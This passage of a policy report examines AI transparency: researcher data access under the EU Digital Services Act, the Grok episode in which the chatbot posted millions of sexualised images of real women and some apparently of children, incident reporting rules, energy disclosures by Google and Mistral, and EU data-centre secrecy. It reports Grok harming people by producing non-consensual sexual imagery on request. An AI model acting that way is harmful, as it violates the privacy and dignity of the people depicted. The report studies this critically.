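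Some researchers have obtained vetted access. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch, a campaign and research group, is using it to study whether Google's AI-written summaries reduce visits to news sites. ChatGPT also answers questions that people might once have looked up on news sites, so researchers could repeat the study with OpenAI's data.

### What a researcher could ask OpenAI for

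Suppose a political scientist at a French university wants to know how often ChatGPT misinforms voters before France's presidential election in April 2027. She could write her own questions and check the answers, as the Civil Liberties Union for Europe did during Hungary's 2026 election. It found that ChatGPT and Google's Gemini often gave unreliable and inconsistent guidance, according to MLex's *ChatGPT, Gemini need stronger electoral prompt safeguards, EU campaigners say* (2026). Such a test can show that errors happen, but not what voters actually asked or how many of them received a wrong answer.

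As a vetted researcher, she could request three things for the four weeks before the vote:

- the number of questions that users in France asked about how, when and where to vote;
- the share of those questions for which ChatGPT searched the web, and the websites it cited most often;
- a random sample of 2,000 of the questions with ChatGPT's answers, after OpenAI has removed identifying details.

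If she found 100 wrong answers in the sample, the error rate would be 5%, give or take about one percentage point. If French users had asked 400,000 such questions, about 20,000 of the answers would have been wrong. Election officials could use that number and the errors themselves to decide which rules to explain better next time.

She could also compare answers that used a web search with those that did not. If searching halved the error rate, an obvious remedy would be for OpenAI to make ChatGPT search whenever someone asks about voting. This comparison would help her application, because the act allows access both for studying risks and for judging whether a company's measures against them are adequate.

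Her application would have to meet the conditions in Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*. She must belong to a research organisation, have no commercial interest in the results, disclose her funding, protect the data and publish her findings free of charge. She must also show that public data would not be enough, which should be easy because people's chats with ChatGPT are private. She could apply through the French regulator, which would make an initial assessment and pass it to the Irish regulator. If the Irish regulator approved her application, it would send OpenAI a formal request on her behalf.

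Privacy would be the hardest condition to meet. Questions about voting can reveal political opinions, which EU law protects more strictly than most personal data, and people sometimes identify themselves in their questions. She might have to read the sample on a secure system that OpenAI controls and take away only her totals.

Trade secrets should be less of an obstacle, because the French request includes neither training data nor model weights. Natali Helberger, a professor of information law in Amsterdam, told Jahangir that researchers might one day seek training data or even model weights if they needed them to identify a risk. OpenAI would have a better argument for withholding answers that involved no search, since it could claim that they fall outside the service the Commission designated. The Irish regulator would then have to decide whether a search engine's duties extend to the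 rest of the chatbot.

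## Grok's sexualised images and the reporting of incidents and misuse

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, made the chatbot Grok and owned the social network X. X had been under the Digital Services Act's strictest rules for more than two years when its users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. A campaign group estimated from a sample that Grok's account on X posted roughly three million sexualised images over eleven days from late December 2025, including pictures of real women and children. The companies could have counted the images exactly, but they published no total at the time.

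### How the images spread

A user could reply to a woman's photo with a request such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok's account would post the altered picture publicly in the same thread. xAI had opened image generation and editing to all users that December, according to a lawsuit described in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026).

On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, the New York Times journalists Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found that Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, about fourteen times as many.

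X limited the feature to paying users on 8 January. About a week later it said that nobody could use Grok's account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. Grok's separate app and website still let people generate sexual images in private.

### Estimating the scale from outside

Researchers began counting Grok's sexualised images while they were still appearing. The first figures came from the non-profit AI Forensics, in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), and from the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh, whose analysis appeared in Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, published larger estimates on 22 January.

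| Estimate | Published | Images examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 5 January | Over 20,000 | 53% showed people in minimal attire |
| Genevieve Oh | 7 January | One day's posts | About 6,700 suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour |
| New York Times | 22 January | 525,000 | At least 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women |
| CCDH | 22 January | 20,000 | 65%, or 3 million, were sexualised images of men, women or children |

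CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok's account had posted on X from 29 December to 8 January and used an AI tool to find the sexualised ones. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of them were sexualised, and that 101 of those appeared to show children. Grok had posted about 4.6 million images in the period, or about 231 for each image in the sample. Scaling up by that ratio gives an estimated 3,002,712 sexualised images, including 23,338 that appeared to show children.

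Random sampling adds little error to the larger figure. With a sample of 20,000 images, the 65% is accurate to within about 0.7 percentage points, so the total would fall between 2.97 and 3.03 million. The figure for children is less certain because it is based on 101 images, and the same calculation gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

Mistakes by the AI tool could matter more than sampling error. *Industrial-Scale Abuse* (2026), an article on an AI news site, gives the tool an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 95%. If the tool caught every sexualised image, that score would mean nearly one in ten of the images it flagged was wrong, and the true total would be about 2.7 million. If every image it flagged was right but it missed some, the total would be about 3.3 million. That range is about ten times as wide as the one from sampling alone.

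The estimate also depends on how CCDH defined a sexualised image. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, CCDH counted any photorealistic image of a person in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, as well as images with sexual poses or fluids. It did not look at users' prompts, so it could not separate altered photos of real people from images Grok made from text alone. Under this definition, a user's joke picture of himself in swimming trunks would count, as Musk's own bikini picture presumably did.

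The New York Times total is lower partly because it covers only women and the journalists chose a conservative method. They used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether the images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. Even so, their total far exceeds the 43,000 videos that Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos, hosted at its peak in 2023.

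Later accounts often dropped CCDH's caveats. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an entry in an international incident monitor, describes all three million images as non-consensual, although CCDH had not tested for consent. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, refers to "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse material. But 23,000 is the middle of a range, and some pictures of children in swimwear may not meet the legal definition of abuse material.

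xAI and X could have settled most of these questions. They had the prompts, the original photos and the accounts that made the requests, so they could have counted the altered photos of real people and perhaps estimated how many people were in them. They could also have counted the private images from Grok's app and website, which none of the four estimates covers.

### What the companies disclosed

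The first apparent admission came on 1 January, when Grok's account posted that there were "isolated cases" of users receiving images of minors in minimal clothing, as CBS News reported. A chatbot generates such replies from a user's prompt, so they should not be treated as a company's findings. In its first official statement, two days later, X's safety team blamed users for prompting Grok to make illegal material and threatened to suspend them, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026).

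X's head of product announced on 6 January that engagement on X had reached a record, but did not mention the images. Musk said on 14 January that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok. That may have been true, but most complaints were about images of people in bikinis and transparent clothing. X and xAI did not respond when the New York Times asked for comment on its estimate.

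xAI later became SpaceX Super Intelligence, part of Musk's rocket company. In November 2026 it said that it had acted promptly to tighten protections after "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, Rankin reports.

Outsiders who study X independently risk being sued or blocked. Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over its collection of data from the site. A court dismissed the case, and Musk's appeal was still pending when CCDH published its Grok estimate. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X also blocked AlgorithmWatch's research into non-consensual sexual images.

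### Where the cases stand

Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines each briefly blocked Grok in January 2026. Other authorities opened investigations that have moved much more slowly.

| Authority | Began | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator | 12 January | Open, with no provisional finding |
| Privacy Commissioner of Canada | 15 January | Found in June that the images had violated privacy law |
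| European Commission | 26 January | Open |
| Attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon | 23 November | Lawsuits just filed |

Ofcom can investigate X but not Grok's developer, xAI. According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), it decided in February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction. On the same day, Ofcom (2026) set out the limits of British online safety law for AI chatbots. Ofcom's researchers then tested Grok on X with their own accounts. In October, Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content, after X fixed a fault that had let some unverified accounts see pornography (Ofcom, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

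The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced an investigation into whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service. Vergnolle found that none of X's three yearly risk reports had assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X or a "related system", the phrase on which the dispute over ChatGPT's chat function also depends. If the Commission agrees, X should have assessed Grok's image tools before launch, though this would have produced a forecast of the danger without a count of the images.

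Regulators with formal powers have still relied publicly on outside figures. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) opens with news reports of the number of images. Narcity's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* (2026) reports that the commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, cited researchers' figure of more than 6,000 images an hour when he presented the findings. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) reports that Virginia and Oregon cite CCDH's estimate in their lawsuits. Ten months after the episode, the best public evidence of its size was still a sample of 20,000 images.

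### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

California's SB 53 would not have required a report, since the images fit none of its definitions of a critical safety incident. The EU's AI Act has a broader definition. A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
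- a breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The third item could cover mass-produced sexual images of real people, because privacy and dignity are fundamental rights in the EU. Whether anyone must report the incident depends on the kind of AI involved.

Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, mainly those used in sensitive areas such as hiring, education and policing, or built into regulated products. The company that supplies the system must report a serious incident to the authority of the country where it happened. It has 15 days from learning of the incident, 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. It can send an incomplete report first and add to it later. A deployer that notices a serious incident must tell the supplier and the authorities.

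The EU amended the act in 2026 and postponed the main rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Until those rules apply, Article 73's reporting duty will have little effect. A general image generator isn't on the list of high-risk uses, so Article 73 would not have covered Grok's images even without the delay.

Article 55 is more promising. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The code of practice sets deadlines for these reports, including 15 days for breaches of fundamental rights, and xAI signed the chapter that contains them. xAI's main Grok models are almost certainly capable enough to be covered. But the images may have come from a separate, smaller model, which xAI could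 have argued was exempt. The Commission also could not yet fine developers that broke these rules.

The companies knew of the problem by 3 January, when X's safety team responded publicly, so if the duty applied, a 15-day deadline would have expired on 18 January, four days before CCDH published its estimate. A report from xAI could have been much more accurate than CCDH's, but it would have arrived after X had restricted the feature, and the AI Office would have had no duty to publish it. The two-day deadline would have been far more useful, because it would have given a regulator a first count on 5 January, while Grok was still posting hundreds of thousands of images a day.

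The 2026 amendments also banned AI "nudification" tools from December. Vergnolle doubts that new prohibitions are better than vigorous enforcement of the existing ones. The ban may deter companies from offering such tools, but it creates no duty to count the images produced when safeguards fail.

### Reports of child abuse material

US law already requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know of it, but not to search for it. The reports go to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit clearing house that passes them to the police. Replying to a letter Senator Chuck Grassley sent on 8 April, xAI (2026) said it had sent more than 135,000 reports in 2025 and another 127,000 so far in 2026. If it replied by the end of April, it was filing reports at nearly three times the 2025 rate.

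The total does not show that abuse on Grok had tripled, because it also rises when a company detects more cases, as California's count of crisis referrals does. It does not separate images a model generated from images a user uploaded.

The reporting form has a "Generative AI" box, but companies tick it for different reasons, as Pfefferkorn points out in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. NCMEC received about 485,000 reports with an AI component in the first half of 2025, against 67,000 in the whole of 2024. Amazon filed hundreds of thousands of the 2025 reports, mostly after finding existing material in data it had collected for training AI, so the increase isn't evidence of a similar rise in AI-made abuse imagery. Separate boxes for training data, uploads and images generated by a company's own AI would make the figures far more informative.

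Grassley instead complains that millions of reports lack the information police need to act. Eight companies sent 81% of the reports NCMEC received in 2025, so better reporting by a few firms would make a large difference.

A more basic limit of this duty in the Grok episode was that it covers only children, who appeared in about one in 130 of the sexualised images in CCDH's sample. There is no equivalent clearing house for adult women, whom users targeted most.

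### What incident databases count

Stanford's *AI Index Report 2026* reports 362 AI incidents for 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The figures come from the AI Incident Database. Members of the public submit cases, usually with news articles as evidence, and the database's editors decide which to include. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that searches the web for news reports and uses AI to classify them.

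An incident in such a database can be almost any size. The OECD monitor has one entry for the three million Grok images and another, *Canadian Watchdog Finds X's Grok AI Tool Violated Privacy Laws* (2026), for the Canadian privacy ruling about the same images. The second entry makes sense for someone following the news, but a reader who added up the entries would count the regulator's response as a new harm.

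These counts also depend on how much attention journalists pay to AI. Suppose 1,000 people a year suffer serious harm from chatbots, and newspapers report 5% of the cases in one year and 8% in the next. A database would show a rise from 50 incidents to 80 even though the number of victims had not changed. It can also show a fall when harm has not fallen, because editors lose interest in a type of story after running it several times. Grok's images were public and some showed famous women, whereas a chatbot that encourages self-harm in private may go unreported until a family sues.

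The rise from 233 to 362 probably reflects some real increase in harm, since far more people used AI in 2025, but nobody can say how much. The databases are better for discovering new kinds of harm and finding cases to investigate than for measuring how common harm is. A regulator that had read the early entries on "nudifying" apps would have known what to ask xAI before it opened image editing to everyone.

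### Company threat reports

Developers can see misuse that never reaches the press, and several publish threat reports about it. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic described a criminal who had used its programming agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. The company could explain how he chose his targets and wrote his ransom demands because it had his conversations with the agent. Other companies can use such details to recognise the same methods.

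Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 also presents selected case studies without rates. Anthropic chooses them from the cases it caught, so ten cases of fraud in one report, after five in the last, would not show that fraud had doubled. A bank deciding how much to spend on fraud prevention would need to know how many accounts Anthropic banned for fraud, out of how many, and how it looked for them.

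Companies have good reason to withhold some details of their detection methods and open investigations, since a full account would help criminals avoid being caught. That reason is much weaker for a yearly total of bans by type of misuse, and Anthropic already publishes totals of banned accounts elsewhere.

### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can demand the figures that companies leave out. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to explain how they test for, monitor and limit the harm their companion chatbots may do to children. They were Alphabet, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap, xAI and the developer of Character.AI. The FTC issued the orders under its 6(b) power, which lets it study an industry without suspecting anyone of breaking the law.

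xAI therefore had to answer questions from a federal regulator about children's safety only months before Grok's images spread. The questions were about chatbots that act as friends or partners, so a complete and honest answer might have contained nothing about editing photos. A one-off demand can only cover the risks that officials think of when they write it.

The results can also take years to reach the public. The commission sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. On the same schedule, the chatbot study would appear in mid-2029. The companies' individual answers stay largely confidential.

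The 2026 subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic are part of an investigation into possible breaches of consumer protection law. The commission confirmed them in October and is reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. It can demand much more than any transparency law requires, including internal estimates of how often harm occurs, and it can take a company to court over what it finds. But each subpoena covers only one company's records at one time. Two companies may measure the same harm differently, and neither has to produce the figure again the following year.

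### Designing a reporting system

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared reporting systems in nine US industries where safety is critical, including aviation, nuclear power and medicine. They identified seven choices that anyone designing a reporting system for AI has to make. The last column of the table applies these choices to a case like Grok's.

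| Choice | Options | For a case like Grok's |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Learning how to prevent harm, or holding someone responsible | Responsibility first |
| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, employees, users, victims, outsiders, governments | xAI and X to a regulator, with a separate route for victims |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Rights |
| How far the danger has gone | Hazard, exposure to it, near miss or actual harm | Actual harm |
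| Enforcement | Voluntary or compulsory | Compulsory |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Open for companies, confidential for victims |
| What happens next | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | A published total, then an audit of the count |

Whether a reporting system is meant for learning or accountability affects most of the other design choices. Wei and Heim found that few systems manage both, because people will not volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them. xAI had a reason not to publish a count of Grok's sexualised images in January 2026, since Virginia and Oregon would have quoted it in their lawsuits. A voluntary system would probably have failed for the same reason. A confidential, voluntary channel makes more sense for near misses, such as a flaw that staff find and fix before anyone exploits it. The US aviation regulator runs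 at least eight voluntary programmes, with separate ones for pilots, flight attendants, mechanics and others.

Having several reporting channels also makes it easier to notice what a company misses or leaves out. US authorities learn of pesticide injuries from farm workers, doctors, poison centres and laboratories, among others. The women in Grok's images knew about the problem before any regulator did. Many complained on X, and their posts helped journalists but did not produce an official count.

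Overlapping reports can even show what share of incidents a reporting system captures. One study, cited by Wei and Heim, estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the aviation regulator's databases. No comparable estimate exists for AI, so a regulator that received 1,000 incident reports next year would not know whether they covered most cases or a tiny fraction.

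## Energy and water in Google's and Mistral's figures

Companies can meter electricity and water, so these should be easier to report than harm to users, but ten of the thirteen companies in Stanford's 2025 index disclosed nothing about the environmental impact of their flagship models. In the summer of 2025, Mistral and Google each published figures for a single exchange with their chatbots. Mistral reported 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent (a unit that combines the warming effects of different greenhouse gases), and Google 0.03 grams. Much of the gap comes from differences in what the companies counted.

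### Google's median prompt

In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025), Google researchers measured how much power the machines behind the Gemini chatbot drew in May 2025 and divided it by the number of prompts. The median text prompt consumed 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) of electricity, about what a television uses in nine seconds, and 0.26 millilitres of water, or five drops.

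| Source of electricity use | Wh per prompt |
|---|---|
| AI chips while they work on prompts | 0.14 |
| Ordinary processors and memory in the same machines | 0.06 |
| Machines on standby for busy periods or breakdowns | 0.02 |
| Cooling, power conversion and other overheads | 0.02 |

Many earlier studies counted little beyond the first row. When Google's team did the same, and used only the most efficient tenth of its data centres, it got 0.10 Wh. Google chose a method that more than doubled that figure, and explained it in enough detail for others to adopt.

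Google's figure excludes training, users' own devices and the networks that carry prompts to Google, and it covers only text. Google had to know the total energy and the number of prompts to calculate the figure, but it published neither.

Two months earlier, OpenAI's Sam Altman had given a similar figure of 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT prompt. As Elsworth and colleagues point out, he did not explain what the figure included, so nobody can tell which service uses less.

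Google also reported that the energy used by a median prompt fell 33-fold in a year, which implies about 8 Wh in May 2024. It attributes most of the fall to changes in its models. Because energy use can change this quickly, a figure from 2025 is a poor guide to what a prompt uses now.

### Mistral's life-cycle analysis

Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) gives the footprint of a 400-token reply from its assistant, Le Chat, as 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent and 45 millilitres of water. A token is a word or part of a word, so the reply would be roughly 300 words long. The figures come from a life-cycle analysis, which adds up environmental effects from the manufacture of equipment to its use. Mistral worked on the analysis with the consultancy Carbone 4 and the French environment agency, and two other consultancies reviewed the results.

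The statement also gives totals for Mistral Large 2 of 20,400 tonnes of emissions and 281,000 cubic metres of water. It introduces them as the footprint of training, but then describes them as figures for January 2025, "after 18 months of usage". In press coverage, *French AI startup discloses full lifecycle consumption and emissions* attributes the totals to training alone, while ITPro's *Mistral's new sustainability tracker tool shows the impact AI has* attributes them to training and 18 months of use. Mistral released Large 2 in July 2024, so the 18 months must include time before its release.

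If Mistral's total covers only training, training emitted about as much as 18 billion replies. Training emitted less, by an unknown amount, if the total also includes use. A regulator would have to ask Mistral which it covers before comparing the total with any other developer's.

Mistral AI calls the study "a first approximation". No reliable data existed on the manufacture of AI chips, so the company had to estimate that part. Carbone 4 found that hardware made up a significant share of the footprint. Training and use together accounted for 85.5% of the emissions and 91% of the water consumption, according to TechSpot's *How much pollution does AI create?*.

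Mistral suggests that governments could require AI developers to report the total impact of training a model and the impact of each additional reply. It found that a model's footprint is roughly proportional to its size. A public ranking would therefore favour small models, including several that Mistral sells, though this commercial interest doesn't make the suggestion a bad one.

### Why readers can't compare the two

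| | Google | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Median text prompt | 400-token reply |
| Emissions | 0.03 g | 1.14 g |
| Water | 0.26 ml | 45 ml |
| Emissions from electricity | Reduced by Google's clean power purchases | Based on the local grid |
| Manufacture of hardware | In the emissions but not the water | Included |
| Water | Evaporated in data centres | Consumed across the life cycle |
| Training | Excluded | In a separate total, perhaps with use |

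Mistral's published emissions figure is 38 times as high as Google's, partly because the companies treat purchases of clean power differently. Google's local grids emitted an average of 345 grams per kilowatt-hour in 2024, but Google calculated its emissions using 94 grams, after subtracting the clean energy it had bought. At the grid average, the electricity for a median prompt would emit 0.083 grams. Adding Google's 0.010 grams for hardware and other sources gives about 0.09 grams, almost three times the published result. Mistral's figure would then be about 12 times as high as Google's.

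Both methods are legitimate. Google's method gives a company credit for paying for wind and solar power, which may lead to more being built. The grid method more closely reflects the power a data centre draws on a windless night. A regulator could require both, since Google already calculates the two rates.

The water figures differ by a factor of 173. Google counts only the water that evaporates in its data centres and leaves out the water power plants use to generate the electricity. Researchers were still criticising this omission in November 2026, as Mukherjee (2026) reported in *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops*. If power plants evaporated three litres per kilowatt-hour, they would add 0.72 millilitres to each prompt. The total would then be about one millilitre, nearly four times Google's figure but still far below Mistral's 45 millilitres.

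The published information is not enough to explain the rest of the difference. Water for making chips probably accounts for some of it, and Google may also run its models more efficiently because it designs its own chips and processes many prompts at once. The length of the replies also affects the figures. Mistral specifies 400 tokens, but Google doesn't give the length of its median reply, which could be much shorter.

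### Why a median can't give a total

Suppose a service handles 100 prompts. Ninety are short questions that use 0.24 Wh each, and ten start long agent tasks, such as writing and testing a program, that use 24 Wh each.

- The short questions use 21.6 Wh in total.
- The agent tasks use 240 Wh, or 92% of all the energy.
- The median is 0.24 Wh, because most prompts are short questions.
- The mean is 261.6 Wh divided by 100, or about 2.6 Wh, which is eleven times the median.

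Multiplying the median by 100 would give 24 Wh, less than a tenth of the true total. A utility that planned its capacity this way would build far too little.

Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a few very demanding prompts can distort the mean. That is sensible for a person who wants to know how much energy or water one ordinary question uses, but people who plan power supplies also need to count the electricity used by the demanding prompts.

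Google also calculated its median from model averages rather than from the energy used by individual prompts. It ranked the models behind Gemini by average energy per prompt, then reported the average for the model that served the middle prompt. In the example, this method would give 2.6 Wh if one model handled all 100 prompts, but 0.24 Wh if a separate model handled the agent tasks. A company could therefore cut its published figure by more than 90% by sending the same work to different models, without saving any electricity.

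Google could solve most of this problem by publishing the mean and the number of prompts alongside the median. It has both numbers, though it may regard the prompt count as commercially sensitive.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to record the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model" in their technical documentation. Developers who don't know the figure can estimate it from the computing resources they used. Regulators can see the documentation, but the public can't.

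It is unclear whether "energy consumption of the model" includes the energy used to run it. *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (2024) treats this energy as outside the act's reporting rules unless regulators read them broadly, and proposes that they do so. A summary in MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026), by contrast, describes the duty as covering both training and operation. Excluding operation could leave most of a popular model's electricity use out of the documentation.

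The EU's code of practice takes the narrower view. Its *Model Documentation Form* asks for three relevant figures:

| Figure | How the developer reports it | Who can see it on request |
|---|---|---|
| Energy for training | Megawatt-hours, to at least two significant figures | AI Office and national authorities |
| Computing for use | Number of operations for a test task that the developer describes | AI Office and national authorities |
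| Model size | Exact number of parameters, to at least two significant figures | AI Office only; national authorities see a range |

The second row is a poor substitute for energy figures. An old chip can use several times as much electricity as a new one for the same number of operations, and a test task doesn't show how often people use the model. The AI Office must also give a legal basis and a purpose for each request, and can ask only for what it strictly needs, so it doesn't routinely receive energy figures that it could compile into statistics.

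A developer can also enter "N/A" for training energy if a supplier of computing or hardware has withheld critical information, but it must state what kind of information is missing. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, complained to the European Ombudsman that this exemption contradicts the act, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*. His case is strong because the same form asks developers how much computing they used for training, and the act lets them estimate energy from that kind of information. A developer that can report its computing should usually be able to make at least a rough estimate of its energy use.

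In its reply to the complaint, the Commission had said that it could only judge the code as a whole. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*, 2026) and asked the Commission to explain this position (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*). She cannot rewrite the code herself, and she closed the inquiry in October by encouraging the Commission to fulfil the act's aims on energy data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026).

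In spring 2026 the Commission consulted developers and their suppliers on how to measure energy and emissions in both training and use, which may lead to a common method. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* explains that the answers will inform a measurement framework for the act and possibly an energy label for AI. Until the Commission adopts a method, each developer can choose its own and describe it in the form, so even complete forms may not be comparable.

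### Reports from data centres

Separate EU rules cover the data centres where AI runs. The operator of any data centre whose computing equipment needs at least 500 kilowatts must report its energy use, water use and reuse of waste heat, among other things, to a European database. According to Landmark Chambers' *The EU Data Centre Regulation*, the Commission can see all the data, and each country can see the data for its own sites. The public can see only national and EU totals, and the regulation bars authorities from releasing figures for individual sites.

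*Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres' energy and water use* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Europe's data centres used 20.7 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, about as much as Croatia, and more than 8 million cubic metres of water. These totals are probably too low. *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) found that only about 770 data centres had reported by April 2026, or 36% of those that should have, and that the Commission considered only 80% of the data reliable. The totals will rise if more operators report next year, even if no data centre uses more power.

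Even from complete reports, readers could not tell how much electricity AI uses, because operators report a total for each data centre, which may run email and bank records as well as chatbots. A developer that rents machines in ten data centres files nothing under these rules, because the duty falls on the operators.

The totals are also of little use to a town deciding whether its reservoir can supply a new site. Local officials would want to know how much water similar data centres use in a dry August, and they can't find that in the public database.

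Telecompaper's *EU approves data centre energy labelling scheme* reported that a new public label will grade individual data centres from A to G for energy efficiency, water use and clean power from summer 2027, although the European Parliament and the EU's national governments first had two months to object. The grades will measure efficiency rather than total use, so a small data centre and one twenty times its size could both earn an A for energy, even though the larger one would need about twenty times as much electricity. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *EU publishes data-centre rating rules and opens consultation on minimum standards* that the Commission also plans to propose minimum standards in the second quarter of 2027.

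US Senator Ed Markey introduced the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act in February 2024. The bill would have required a federal standards agency to create a voluntary reporting system, but it lapsed when that Congress ended. A shared method would have made figures like Google's and Mistral's easier to compare, though companies could still have chosen to publish nothing.

### How the secrecy clause entered EU law

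In its first draft, the Commission said it would publish the data centre figures in aggregated form, but it did not rule out requests for the details. In early 2024, Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, proposed identical wording that would make all data on individual sites confidential. Schmidt and Joyner found that wording almost unchanged in the final text. The Commission denied copying industry proposals verbatim, as The News reported in *EU denies bowing to tech lobby on data centre green impact*. Landmark Chambers adds that the Commission received more than a hundred submissions and did not adopt some of the other changes Microsoft and DigitalEurope had requested.

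The clause may not survive. The EU has joined the Aarhus Convention, which gives people a right to environmental information. The treaty lets authorities keep commercial information secret, but they have to weigh the public interest in disclosure. Landmark Chambers points to a case in which the treaty's compliance committee ruled against Slovakia for declaring whole categories of nuclear information secret. Lighthouse Reports, a Dutch non-profit newsroom, filed a complaint against the EU's clause in September 2026, and the committee was due to decide in November whether to let it proceed. The Ombudsman made a similar argument against the Commission's blanket secrecy over X's risk assessment.

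### What energy figures would give away

Microsoft gave the Commission two main reasons for secrecy. One was that electricity and data traffic figures would show competitors where demand was growing, and so where to invest. The other was that attackers who knew a data centre's bandwidth could work out how much traffic would overwhelm it, and that the figures could help them find strategically important sites.

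The concern about bandwidth is reasonable, but it does not justify withholding a yearly water total. The commercial argument is better, because a rival might learn something from a sharp rise in electricity use at one site. Publishing the figures a year late would reduce the rival's advantage, and the authorities could still exempt sites that handle sensitive government work. Officials reportedly also worried that operators would stop reporting if the Commission published data for each site. But confidentiality has not secured wide cooperation, since only 36% of operators have reported under the secrecy clause.

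Developers worry that energy figures might reveal a model's size or running costs. Energy per prompt reveals little about costs. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for a million of Google's median prompts would cost about $24. A rival would learn nothing from this about what Google spends on chips or staff.

A more serious concern is that rivals could infer a model's size from its energy use, because Mistral found that a model's footprint grows with its size. But many other things affect energy use. Elsworth and colleagues cite two measurements of the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, that differ by a factor of six because the testers ran it under different conditions. Many newer models also use only a small part of their network for each prompt, so their energy use is a poor guide to their full size. A rival who tried to estimate size from Google's 0.24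 Wh, which comes from a service that runs several models, could be wrong by a wide margin.

Reporting training energy would reveal more. Suppose a developer reports that training took 50,000 megawatt-hours, and a rival assumes that the chips carried out 10^21 operations per megawatt-hour. The rival would estimate 5 × 10^25 operations in total, half the threshold in California's SB 53. It could not work out the model's size or the amount of training data from that total, since a smaller model trained on more data can need the same computing. But it would know roughly how much the developer had invested in the model, the kind of information Google withheld from the Stanford index as a trade secret.

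That is an argument for giving exact training figures only to a regulator. The EU's form already does this for model size, giving the AI Office the exact number and others a range. A law could require developers to publish a similar range for training energy, along with their total electricity use and the energy their models need for a standard set of tasks.

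## New York's disclosure rules for employers that use AI

Two rules in New York require reports from employers, who deploy AI tools, rather than from the tools' developers, who can't see whom an employer turns down or lays off. New York City's Local Law 144 requires companies that screen job applicants with certain automated tools to publish a bias audit every year. New York State asks companies that announce mass layoffs whether automation contributed. Few employers have published an audit, and none appears to have reported that automation contributed to a layoff.

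### The impact ratio

Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The law covers tools for hiring and promotion. Employers must have an independent auditor test each tool every year, and must post a summary of the results on their websites. They must also tell candidates that they use the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

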